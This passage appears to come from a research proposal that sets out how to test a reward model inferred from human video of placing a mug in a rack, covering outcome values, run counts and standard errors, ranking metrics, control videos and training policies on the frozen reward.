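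The experimenters would set the value of every outcome in advance and calculate the true returns from the simulator's state. For the mug, the values are the usual 10, 4 and 0, plus values for unplanned outcomes such as a cracked mug. The experimenters should also list which comparisons can be inferred from the video under the stated assumptions. The order of the mat and the floor can't be, so a model that ranks those two correctly has used general knowledge about kitchens. They should report such comparisons separately.

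The test executions need to include quick and slow successes, drops, near misses, wrong objects, hovering, and mugs that the robot puts in the rack and then knocks out. They also need to include repeated runs of the same policies, because a policy's average return can't be estimated reliably from one run. Reaching for the rack returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $5/\sqrt n$. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.5, so the true advantage of 1 point over the mat is only two standard errors, compared with four for 400 runs.

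The inferred returns must be calculated with the same sum, discount and attempt length as the later training. Kendall's tau would then measure how well they rank trajectories, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would measure how well they rank policies, using the true average returns instead of a person's ranking. The true regret of the policy with the highest inferred average return should be reported with both, because a correlation can be high even when the top-ranked policy is a poor one.

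This test also needs two controls, the clock and a second source video that shows a different task in the same kitchen, such as taking the mug out of the rack. If changing the video barely changes the reward, the model is scoring whatever looks like competent work. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check with written instructions, scoring every execution under every instruction and measuring how far the matching pairs stood out. RynnValue's margin was 0.79, against 0.67 for the best alternative. The same check could use source videos instead of instructions, and running it with both would show how much the written instruction adds.

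Finally, the experimenters would freeze the learned reward and train several policies on it with different random seeds. They would also train control policies on the true reward, using the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of practice. They would regularly measure the true return and the frequency of each type of failure, and keep training after the success rate levels off, since policies may start exploiting the learned reward late. They would then run a smaller number of trials on a real robot to check whether the result depends on the simulator.

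The test is manageable in simulation. Five training runs on each of two rewards, at the 5,040 attempts per run that Luo and colleagues used, come to about 50,000 attempts per task. The human footage takes a few minutes to film and needs only a phone and a mug.
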